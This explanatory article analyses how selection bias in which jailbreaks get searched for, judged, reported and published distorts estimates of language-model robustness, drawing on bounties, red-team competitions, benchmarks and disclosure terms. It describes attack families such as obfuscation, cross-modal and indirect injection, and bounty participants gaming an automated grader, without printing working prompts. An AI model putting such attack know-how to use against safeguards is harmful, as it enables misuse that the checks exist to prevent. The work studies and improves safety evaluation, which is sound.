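# Selection bias in reported jailbreaks and what it does to estimates of model robustness

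## What a jailbreak report says about a model's robustness

Selection bias in reported jailbreaks is the error in estimates of an AI model's robustness that arises when known jailbreaks differ systematically from all the jailbreaks that exist. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, these safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Robustness is how rarely a specified population of attackers gets past the safeguards, or how much effort they need to do so. Nobody observes robustness directly, so developers, governments and customers infer it from jailbreaks that somebody looked for, found, judged successful and chose to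 report. Each of those steps depends on people and their incentives as well as on the model.

Red teams, groups that simulate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, do much of the searching for jailbreaks. Xander Davies's team at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies also run bug bounties, standing offers to reward outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic has opened a separate programme on the platform HackerOne, where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. Academics publish attacks too, and the mix of sources matters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed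 safeguards, whereas earlier work had relied mainly on academic attacks.

A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether an attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that the judge counts as successful. Some successes are far more useful to an attacker than others. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a range of prohibited requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts it with a one-off toxic remark and compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information.

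A jailbreak report and a robustness test can give very different impressions of the same model, as they did for Claude Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* recounts how an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model days after launch. Yet when FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models in 2026, Fable 5 was one of the two that held against all of them. The report and the test result are compatible, because a narrow jailbreak is little evidence of how hard it would be to find a universal one.

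### Three quantities that go by the name of robustness

People use "robustness" to mean at least three things. One is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, given a stated distribution of requests and attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests models and runs red-teaming competitions, publishes figures of this kind in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across the 24 models in its November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

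Another measure is the effort an attacker needs for a first success, in hours, queries or money. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines the building blocks of known attacks, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would pay to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain tested, and $24 for cyber alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, so that figure is a lower limit on what an attacker using the toolkit would pay (statisticians call such a result censored).

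Two models that have both been jailbroken can differ in how much effort the jailbreak took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but it also describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A list of which models have been jailbroken would not show that difference.

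The remaining quantity is the chance that the next attack is of a kind nobody has recorded, which statisticians call the missing mass. Results on known attacks provide almost no information about it. If a developer trains a model against every published technique, its attack success rate on those techniques will fall, but that drop doesn't measure how the model will handle a new one. FAR.AI reports that the two strongest models withstood the attacks it ran, but notes that it tested a representative set rather than every existing attack, and calls the result a floor.

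It is tempting to convert the chance per attempt into effort. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

and a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work through that example and warn that it need not describe adaptive attacks or requests of differing difficulty. The second warning matters a good deal. Take two models with invented numbers. On model A every harmful request succeeds 10% of the time. On model B a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both have a per-attempt rate of 10%. After 50 tries at each request, an attacker has broken over 99% of the requests on A and still only 10% on B.

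Real models show a milder version of this effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models under 49 generation settings. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

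### What an attack success rate estimates

An ASR looks like a property of a model, much as a boiling point is a property of a liquid. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is an estimate of something else, and that a tester has to say what. They define a probabilistic threat model with three components:

- a success criterion s, which takes a response and the request behind it and returns 1 if the response really is undesirable and 0 if not;
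- a goal distribution D, which states how likely each harmful request is;
- conditions C, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, and whatever else governs the attack.

These, together with a rule for combining repeated attempts, determine the attack success probability, which is the estimand, the quantity the ASR is supposed to estimate. In an actual test, a judge stands in for s, a finite list of requests for D, and one particular attack with one particular budget for C. Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate belongs to the whole test and not to the model alone. A tester who uses a different attack, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method can get a different number from the same model.

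The success criterion alone can change an attack's measured success rate from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. A judge that only checks whether stock refusal phrases are absent counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, or 96.0%. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4, or 2.7%. When the team read the 50 final responses from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which suggests that the first judge counted many failed attacks as successes.

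The choice of requests can also make a jailbreak report misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each category of prohibited use. In the political activities category, they found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high attack success rate (ASR) in that category is weak evidence about a model's safety, because the requests poorly represent the harmful goals the category is meant to cover.

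The same paper criticizes a published comparison that combined attempts differently for two attack methods. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31 on the same model, but the first sampled 392 responses per request and succeeded if the best of them passed, while the second sampled only one. With 392 samples, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time yields at least one success with probability 0.98. The two figures therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them does not show which method is better. Published figures still mix these units. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological results as the chance of a break within one attempt, while its results for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes) count successes within 15 attacks.

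A single jailbreak report needs even more context than an ASR. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and compares two possible harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. One harmful output among the 520 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 1.54. That calculation also requires knowing the number of prompts, whereas a typical bug bounty submission describes the attempt that worked without a count of those that failed. A reproduced failure does establish that the model can produce the output, which no clean result could refute.

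### From a working attack to a public record

That missing count is one symptom of a longer process. A working attack has to pass five steps before it turns up in a paper, a database or a news story. Somebody searches the region where it lies. The search comes upon it. A judge counts the result as a success. The finder reports it to a developer, a government institute or a competition organiser. Then somebody publishes it. No step can happen without the one before, so the chance that the attack enters the record is a product of conditional probabilities:

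P(in the record) = P(searched for) × P(found | searched for) × P(judged a success | found) × P(reported | judged a success) × P(published | reported)

Attacks, and facts about them, are lost at every stage from discovery to publication. Finding an attack is hard. In Gray Swan's totals, only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers broke a model at least once. Reporting loses detail even in academic papers. Many attack methods have adjustable settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the convention of giving one headline attack success rate for one setting, since other settings can succeed on requests where the best one fails. Publishing can remove more detail. The Star carried an account of a system that gave a recipe for a lethal mixture after thousands of automated prompts, but the New York Times had agreed to withhold the system's name, so the public cannot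 count that jailbreak against any model.

Because the probabilities multiply, modest differences at each step become large differences in the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 working attacks in English and 1,000 equally effective ones in a language few red-teamers speak. The five probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 for the English attacks, and 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for the others. Their products are 0.108 and 0.009, so on average the record will contain 108 attacks in English and 9 in the other language. A reader who assumes the record is representative will conclude that the model is twelve times as exposed in English, when it is equally exposed in both languages.

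### Three ways for a result to go missing

Whether such losses distort an estimate depends on why the results are missing. The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Here, Y is the result of a test, such as its ASR. X is the set of facts recorded about every test, such as the model, the type of attack and the date, whatever happened to the result. R is 1 if the result becomes public and 0 if it does not.

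Results are missing completely at random when P(R = 1 | Y, X) is the same for every test. This would happen if a server fault destroyed a random tenth of a red team's logs. The team's estimates would be less precise, but the surviving tests would still be a fair sample.

Results are missing at random when P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X), meaning that among tests with the same recorded facts X, the result Y is unrelated to the chance of publication. The name is misleading, because some kinds of results can still go missing more often than others. For example, an institute might list all its tests by domain, publish every cyber result, and publish a random fifth of its biological results. If the model resists biological requests better than cyber ones, the plain average of the published results understates its robustness. Within each domain, though, the published results are still a fair sample.

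Results are missing not at random when the chance of publication depends on how well the attack worked (Y), even after accounting for the observed covariates (X). This happens when a researcher tries an attack on eight models and writes up only the three where it worked, which makes models look weaker. It also happens when a red team withholds its most effective jailbreak until the developer has a fix, which makes the model look stronger. We cannot tell which case applies from the reported results alone, because that would require the missing values.

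### When the average of the reported results is right

The size of the error follows from two lines of algebra. Let E stand for the average over all tests that people ran, reported or not, and assume that they reported at least some:

E[Y | R = 1] = E[RY] / E[R]

E[Y | R = 1] = E[Y] + Cov(R, Y) / E[R]

The first line holds because R is 0 or 1, so RY equals Y for reported results and 0 for the rest. The second line uses the definition of covariance, Cov(R, Y) = E[RY] − E[R]E[Y]. The mean of the reported results therefore equals the true mean only if the covariance is zero, meaning that reporting is uncorrelated with the result. The covariance is divided by E[R], the share of tests that get reported, so the same covariance produces a larger bias when a smaller share is reported.

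In a hypothetical set of 100 tests of one model, 20 have an ASR of 60% and 80 have an ASR of 5%, so the true mean is 16%. If testers report half of the high results and a tenth of the low ones, the reported results are ten high and eight low, with a mean of 35.6%. If the two reporting rates are swapped, as might happen if testers keep dangerous findings to themselves, the reported mean is 7.6%. More testing does not correct this bias, because the expected means barely change with 100,000 tests if the reporting rates stay the same.

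A list of only successful jailbreaks is the extreme case of selection bias, because the success rate on it is 100% for every model, however robust. Gray Swan counts 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, and can calculate the success rate of 2.8% only because it also kept the failed attempts.

The mean in these equations is taken over tests that somebody ran, and even complete reporting would not show whether those tests resemble the requests and attackers in the threat model. When results go unreported, the covariance depends on the kind of missingness. It is zero if results are missing completely at random. If they are missing at random, it may be nonzero overall but is zero within each group of tests that share the same X. An analyst who has results from every group and knows how many tests were run in each can then average within groups and weight each average by that group's share of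 all tests. If results are missing not at random, some covariance can remain within the groups, and weighting by X will not generally remove it.

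## Who searches for jailbreaks, and where they look

People who search for jailbreaks don't choose at random which models, kinds of request, languages and types of attack to spend time on. Few of them log their hours, so the evidence about their choices comes mostly from a handful of programmes that logged them, the published literature and competitions.

### What draws searchers to a target

Prize money is the easiest influence to trace, because organisers publish the terms. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The programmer Simon Willison complained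 on his blog that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, when an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. His criticism of the headline result is fair, but it applies less to the incentives, because payouts rose with the number of questions answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, although nobody found a universal jailbreak.

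But the terms shaped what people looked for. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on an automated checklist as the answers of a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that in most of the highest-scoring reports, participants had exploited the checklist, either by rewording the questions until they looked harmless or by getting the model to produce very long answers. Many of these answers were much less useful than one would expect from their scores. Since an answer qualified for payment once it reached the threshold, participants had little financial reason to look for anything stronger.

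Fame and easy access attract a different group of people to a model. Davies describes how a new model can look very robust in its developer's documentation, but people on Twitter then quickly post toxic outputs from it. Access also influences which models researchers study. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran their main tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a model that anyone can download, partly because its documentation emphasises local use.

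Their experiments also show how much a tool's settings can affect what it finds. The tool looked for six categories of failure, a broader set than jailbreaks that included data leaks and misuse of tools. With a rule that required broad coverage of the categories, it found 47 vulnerabilities across all six. Without the rule, it found 44 in only two categories, a difference that the totals alone would hide. Three human experts with the same query budget found 12 vulnerabilities and missed one category. The team scored its own results on a single model, so the exact counts may not carry over to other models, but the model and scoring were the same with and without the rule.

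### How effort turns into discoveries

Suppose that a technique works against a model and that a searcher finds it at a rate of λ per hour. If the searcher has not found it yet, the chance of finding it in the next short interval dt is λ dt. Let S(E) be the chance that the technique is still undiscovered after E hours. Then

S(E + dt) = S(E) × (1 − λ dt), so dS/dE = −λS(E)

Since S(0) = 1, the solution is S(E) = exp(−λE), and

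P(found within E hours) = 1 − exp(−λE)

S is the survival function and λ is the hazard, the rate of success among searches that have not yet succeeded. The formula covers searching and finding, the first two steps toward a public record, because E = 0 when nobody searches.

In a hypothetical example, a model is vulnerable to 100 text attacks and 100 image attacks, and each hour spent searching for either kind has the same small chance, λ = 0.001, of finding any given attack of that kind. If people spend 2,000 hours on text and 100 on images, they will find about 86 text attacks and 10 image attacks, even though the model is equally exposed to both. The chance of finding a given attack in E hours is close to λE when λE is small, so we can't tell from a short list of known jailbreaks alone whether they are hard to find (low λ) or hardly anyone looked (low E).

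The derivation assumes that the rate stays constant. To pool several people's hours we also need them to search independently, in which case their chances of failure multiply and the exponents add:

P(anyone finds it) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + …))

If all searchers have the same rate, the chance of finding a technique depends only on the total hours worked, but if their skill differs, it also depends on how many people share those hours. Suppose nine searchers in ten have a rate of 0.001 per hour and the tenth has a rate of 0.1 (invented numbers again). One randomly chosen person who works for 100 hours finds the technique 19% of the time, because that person is probably unskilled. A hundred randomly chosen people who work for one hour each find it 65% of the time, because the group almost certainly includes some experts. A report of "100 hours of red teaming" could describe either arrangement.

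Shared playbooks, by contrast, make total search hours overstate how thoroughly people have looked for techniques outside the playbook. Ten people who each search for 30 hours at λ = 0.01 will find a technique 95% of the time if they work independently. If all ten go through the same list in the same order, they search no more than one person would, and the chance drops to 26%. A playbook also makes the attacks on it much quicker to find. When Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes, it used a public attack that it already knew.

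### What the benchmarks cover

Published research gives some evidence of where effort has gone. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used 932 papers about attacks on language models to check whether the standard benchmarks, taken together, test the range of attacks in the literature. The papers date from 2023 to the first half of 2026 and came from a database kept by Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools.

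A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from the papers. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known gradient-based attack appears under 29 names in 376 papers. The team sorted the attacks into a taxonomy with 507 end categories, or leaves. Attacks from the papers fill 401 of these, and the team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

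They then placed each leaf in a matrix of four rows and six columns. The rows describe what the attacker wants and come from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software engineers use. The team dropped two of its six headings, spoofing and repudiation, as irrelevant to attacks on a running model. The columns describe which layer of defence the attack gets around. For example, obfuscation gets around input filters, and cross-modal attacks use images or audio where the safety measures cover only text. Indirect injection delivers a prompt injection through outside material that the model wrongly trusts. Some attacks could fit two rows, so the team classed an attack as a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and as hijacking if it succeeds when the model takes an action. The taxonomy already implied a column for 333 leaves, and the team assigned the remaining 174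 one by one.

The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and marks the cells that at least one of three benchmarks tests.

| Attacker's target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
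| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful behaviours with 18 attack methods, covers all four tested cells in the safety bypass row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test models that use tools, cover the other two tested cells, bringing the total to six of 24, or 25%. The paper's own mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, although the paper describes the three benchmarks as non-overlapping. Only HarmBench does not overlap with the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

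The 18 untested cells include the whole service disruption row and the whole model internals column. Elsewhere, the benchmarks test system hijacking and information extraction only through indirect injection, and they don't test indirect injection as a way of getting harmful text. Fourteen of the 18 cells contain published attacks, 98 leaves in all. One of these attacks, which uses model internals, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the popular gradient-based attack on the same set of harmful requests.

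Five cells in the table contain no leaves. Iyer and colleagues think that three of them are gaps in the literature and that the other two would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once. But two benchmarks already test one of the supposed gaps, extracting information by indirect injection. Either that work is missing from the corpus or it is classified elsewhere, so an empty cell is weak evidence that nobody has looked for that kind of attack.

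The benchmarks reach six cells, or four if partial coverage doesn't count. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 of the attacks, it chose the same row for 94.5% of them and the same cell for 80.5%. Classification errors affect the leaf counts but not the six tested cells, because the researchers placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation. Weighting by leaves instead of cells makes a bigger difference. It raises coverage from 25% to about 80%, since the benchmarks test the areas that researchers write about most. Iyer and colleagues reject the 80% figure because it equates research attention with threat. But the 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, which is also hard to defend. For jailbreaks in the narrow sense, only the safety bypass row matters, and there the benchmarks reach four of six cells and 364 of 377 leaves.

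The database is itself a selected sample. It contains only eight of the 26 attack papers within its scope that an independent survey cites, although the taxonomy includes the techniques from the other 18. Iyer and colleagues argue that if the database over-represents popular topics, unpopular ones must be even more neglected than they report. This seems backwards, because the full literature would then contain a larger share of work on unpopular topics than the database does.

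The corpus also includes only English papers, so it provides very little evidence about how much searching goes on in other languages. The mix of attacks has also changed over time, with safety bypass falling from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, and hijacking growing from 5% to 16%. Private test suites may cover cells that public benchmarks miss, so the share of the matrix that somebody tests is at least a quarter.

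### Two crowds against similar safeguards

Two quite different groups attacked Anthropic's classifiers within a few months. For the bounty, a language model scored 800 applications for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited the 405 highest scorers. Most of them had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bounties full time. In February 2025 the company then put a guarded model online for anyone to attack. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results.

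| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Questions | ten, on CBRN weapons | eight, on chemical weapons |
| People counted | 183 active participants | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Answered every question | no report, out of 113 | four people |
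| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, plus a borderline case |

The open crowd did better than the invited experts, but the two groups faced different safeguards, so the results don't show that the crowd was more skilled. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product, and Anthropic had reduced that problem by the time of the demonstration. Demonstration participants could also check their answers with an automated grader as they went, whereas for most of the bounty, participants got one retry after feedback on their submission.

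Even with identical safeguards and equally skilled people, a difference between zero and one universal jailbreaks would be unremarkable. If the true rate were one per 3,700 hours, the discovery function would give a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The bounty hours are also uncertain, because Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

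The success rate also depends on which participants are counted. In all, 13,960 users tried the demonstration and spent over 10,000 hours on it, but Anthropic counted only the 339 who passed at least one question, to focus on people with some jailbreaking experience. Four people cleared all eight levels, which is 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of all users. The bounty's definition of an active participant is also related to the outcome, because it required at least 15 queries and at least three blocks by the classifiers. Someone who got through with fewer than three blocks would not have counted as active.

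The timing doesn't fit a constant success rate well. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If four successes fell at random over seven equally busy days, all four would land in the last two days less than 1% of the time. Late successes are expected in a task with several stages, because people have to pass the early stages before they can finish. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort.

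A later version of the same defence allows a cleaner comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that bounty participants attacked with 569,000 queries. They found five serious vulnerabilities but no jailbreak that got the model to answer every target question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguards were the same but the searchers differed, so the bounty participants' results were a poor guide to what the experts could do.

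Because effort varies between their tests, Cunningham and colleagues report vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which amounts to estimating λ with a query as the unit of effort. An older system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and a newer one had two in 226,000. The newer system's rate is about half as high, but with so few vulnerabilities the difference could be due to chance. If both systems had the same rate and queries were independent, the newer one would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

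### Developers' effort and model capability

Developers also shape the record through their choices about which attacks to look for and defend against, and Davies thinks these choices affect a model's robustness more than its capability does. He draws on a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked a range of models in many situations. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, tended to be somewhat harder to break, but the effect was far smaller than the 40-fold difference his team had measured between two models. He attributes gains of that size to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks.

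A mild trend in a competition can't establish that on its own. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies says, and companies that build capable models may also have more money to spend on safeguards. His comparison within one model is better evidence. The team needed around five hours to jailbreak the model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Capability can't explain a gap within a single model. Some requests may be easier to disguise, but a defence built specifically for biological misuse is the more obvious explanation.

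A short list of recent jailbreaks in a domain can mean either that people have searched it hard and developers have fixed what they found, or that nobody has searched it. Outside experts help developers find and fix weaknesses, as Davies's team did with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heavy searching produces many findings at first, but new ones take longer to find once developers have acted on the earlier ones.

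### The case for concentrating the search

Concentrating the search can still be reasonable, because expert time is scarce and a jailbreak that helps somebody build a chemical weapon is far worse than one that produces an insult. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing test questions that a malicious person would need answered. On that view, spreading effort evenly over models, languages and harms would waste most of it.

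The discovery function gives a rough idea of how far to take this. Let H be the harm avoided by finding a technique before an attacker does. The value of one more hour of searching is the harm times the chance of finding the technique in that hour:

value of the next hour = Hλ exp(−λE)

The value falls as E grows, because the technique is more likely to have been found already. As an invented example, suppose two domains each have one undiscovered technique and λ = 0.01, but the harm in one is ten times the harm in the other. A team with 1,000 hours should give the first 230 to the more harmful domain and divide the rest equally, for totals of 615 and 385 hours.

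That calculation needs λ for both domains, and a team can estimate λ only by searching. After E hours without a find, we can rule out values of λ above about 3/E per hour with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced a find at least 95% of the time. For the 4,720 hours of the invited bounty, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, and it applies only to people like the participants, whom Anthropic had screened for ethics among other things. Where nobody has searched, E is zero and the data can't rule out any rate, so an attacker who fails in well-defended domains can try these unsearched ones next without the data putting any limit on how often they would succeed.

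Searching more widely may not greatly reduce the number of vulnerabilities found. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the search required to cover many categories found slightly more vulnerabilities in total than the search free to concentrate on a few.

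## What gets reported and what stays private

Someone who has finished attacking a model, successfully or not, still has to decide whom to tell. One ratio determines how far those decisions distort the public record. Let p be the share of tests in which the attack succeeds, r₁ the chance that a successful test becomes public, and r₀ the chance that a failed one does. Then, on average,

published successes / published failures = p / (1 − p) × r₁ / r₀

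Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of tests. If people publish successes five times as readily as failures, 36% of the published tests will be successes. If they publish failures five times as readily as successes, only 2% will be. Nobody can work out the ratio of these publication rates, r₁ / r₀, from published tests alone, so most of the evidence about it concerns reporters' incentives and the rules they work under.

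### Academics and security companies

Academics have an incentive to publish successful attacks. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, urges researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability and complains that jailbreaks are becoming "a new ImageNet competition", a reference to the image-recognition benchmark on which research groups competed for the top score. In such a contest, researchers can publish an attack that beats the previous best, but usually not one that falls short. We can't learn how many attacks fell short from a survey of the literature, because it covers only published papers.

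The failed attacks that papers report are often other researchers' methods. Authors rerun these older methods for comparison and benefit if they do badly. The comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival only one shows how uneven these tests can be.

A company that sells security testing gets good publicity from breaking a famous model, but usually not from failing to break one. Rankings change that, because a model that withstands attack is also a result. Gray Swan states that it publishes every result on its tracker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports FAR.AI's two failed searches for a universal jailbreak and what they implied about an attacker's costs. How informative such a failure is depends on the quality of the search. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models FAR.AI had failed to break, to help with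 cyberattacks.

The same company can also follow different rules for different clients. In the press release for its tracker, Gray Swan (2026) contrasts its public evaluations, which it pays for and has editorial control over, with the private ones it conducts for AI labs. Readers who see only the public evaluations don't know whether the private results are better or worse.

Even a company that wants publicity may delay publishing a jailbreak. Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI security, found jailbreaks that got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to give instructions on biological weapons and contract killings. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and wrote again about a week later. The findings became public around the end of September, and Moonshot has opened an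 internal review. For about two months, a count of the models' public jailbreaks would have missed these. Statisticians treat such delays as a form of truncation, because a count made on any date leaves out jailbreaks that are not yet public.

### Bounty hunters

Bounty hunters have a strong incentive to report successful jailbreaks to the company that pays them, but the company decides whether anyone else hears about them. AI Frontiers reports that researchers seeking OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for CBRN jailbreaks must be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and submit findings without seeing the grading rubric. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks elsewhere without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

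Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the article, have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the important part of the evidence is the terms themselves, which they quote directly.

Under such terms, the public learns about a bounty mainly from the developer's summary. A summary can include successful attacks, as when Anthropic reported counts of serious vulnerabilities in its classifiers. But the developer chooses the categories, and "no universal jailbreak" is the result it has most reason to announce. A bounty can therefore make the company very likely to learn of successful attacks, while everyone else is more likely to hear about the failed ones.

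Confidentiality can also keep a finding from other companies whose models share the flaw. According to AI Frontiers, it is unclear whether the NDAs allow someone who reports a jailbreak to one company to warn others whose models are also vulnerable. If the finder doesn't warn them, one developer will know about the jailbreak, but it will not appear in the other models' records.

Some people may refuse to take part in bounties. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News were largely critical, and one who was interested in the area wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stay away. If many do, a bounty that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model is robust than the hours spent on it suggest.

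Anthropic's newer channel, which covers only cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, has much looser terms. Anyone can submit without an NDA, though the channel doesn't pay. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. Because Anthropic's CBRN programme remains closed, AI Frontiers attributes the cyber channel's openness to the pressure Anthropic was under after the government forced Fable 5 offline. That is plausible, but a company could also reasonably think that details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to release than details of a cyber one.

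### What developers publish about their own models

Developers report many of their safety tests in system cards, which accompany a model's release, and they choose what to include. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that the safety results developers published generally came from a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cite other researchers' finding that evaluations of leading models up to March 2024 had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Those figures are old by the standards of the field. Government testers weren't always more open. The UK institute had just published results for five models without naming any of them, so readers couldn't use the results to judge a particular model.

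Developers have reasons to publish the attacks that failed. AI Frontiers points out that they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside red teams, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. They also grade the severity of submissions themselves. Liability may also discourage disclosure. In 2024 legal scholars warned that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could later help somebody sue for negligence. Their warning doesn't show that any particular company stayed silent for this reason.

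Developers may privately share findings that they don't publish. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged repositories of jailbreaks through a confidential channel, so a developer's competitors may know about jailbreaks that its customers don't. An issue brief from the Forum notes that developers may also share early red-team findings informally with governments.

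### Independent jailbreakers and criminals

People who jailbreak models for fame post screenshots of their successes and leave out their failed attempts, so for mild jailbreaks, successes are far more likely to become public than failures. Reporting a more serious jailbreak is riskier for the person who does it. AI Frontiers notes that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbours, which are companies' promises not to punish good-faith research, may not protect the people who do it. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes these promises cover.

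An independent researcher may also have nowhere to send a report. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google offers feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products, but neither lets a researcher describe how a jailbreak works.

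Someone who gets a rude joke out of a chatbot can post it freely, but someone who gets weapons instructions has to choose between publishing something dangerous, signing a restrictive NDA and staying silent. We should therefore expect serious jailbreaks to be under-represented in what independent jailbreakers publish, which means that their unpublished results are missing not at random.

Criminals have little reason to publish their jailbreak attempts, because publishing a successful one gives the developer a chance to fix it and publishing a failed one gains them nothing. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that criminals sometimes succeed, but not how often they try. Developers can see some of this activity by monitoring their own services. Anthropic has warned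 that without legitimate, well-paid reporting channels, someone malicious who finds a jailbreak may prefer to sell it on the black market.

### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

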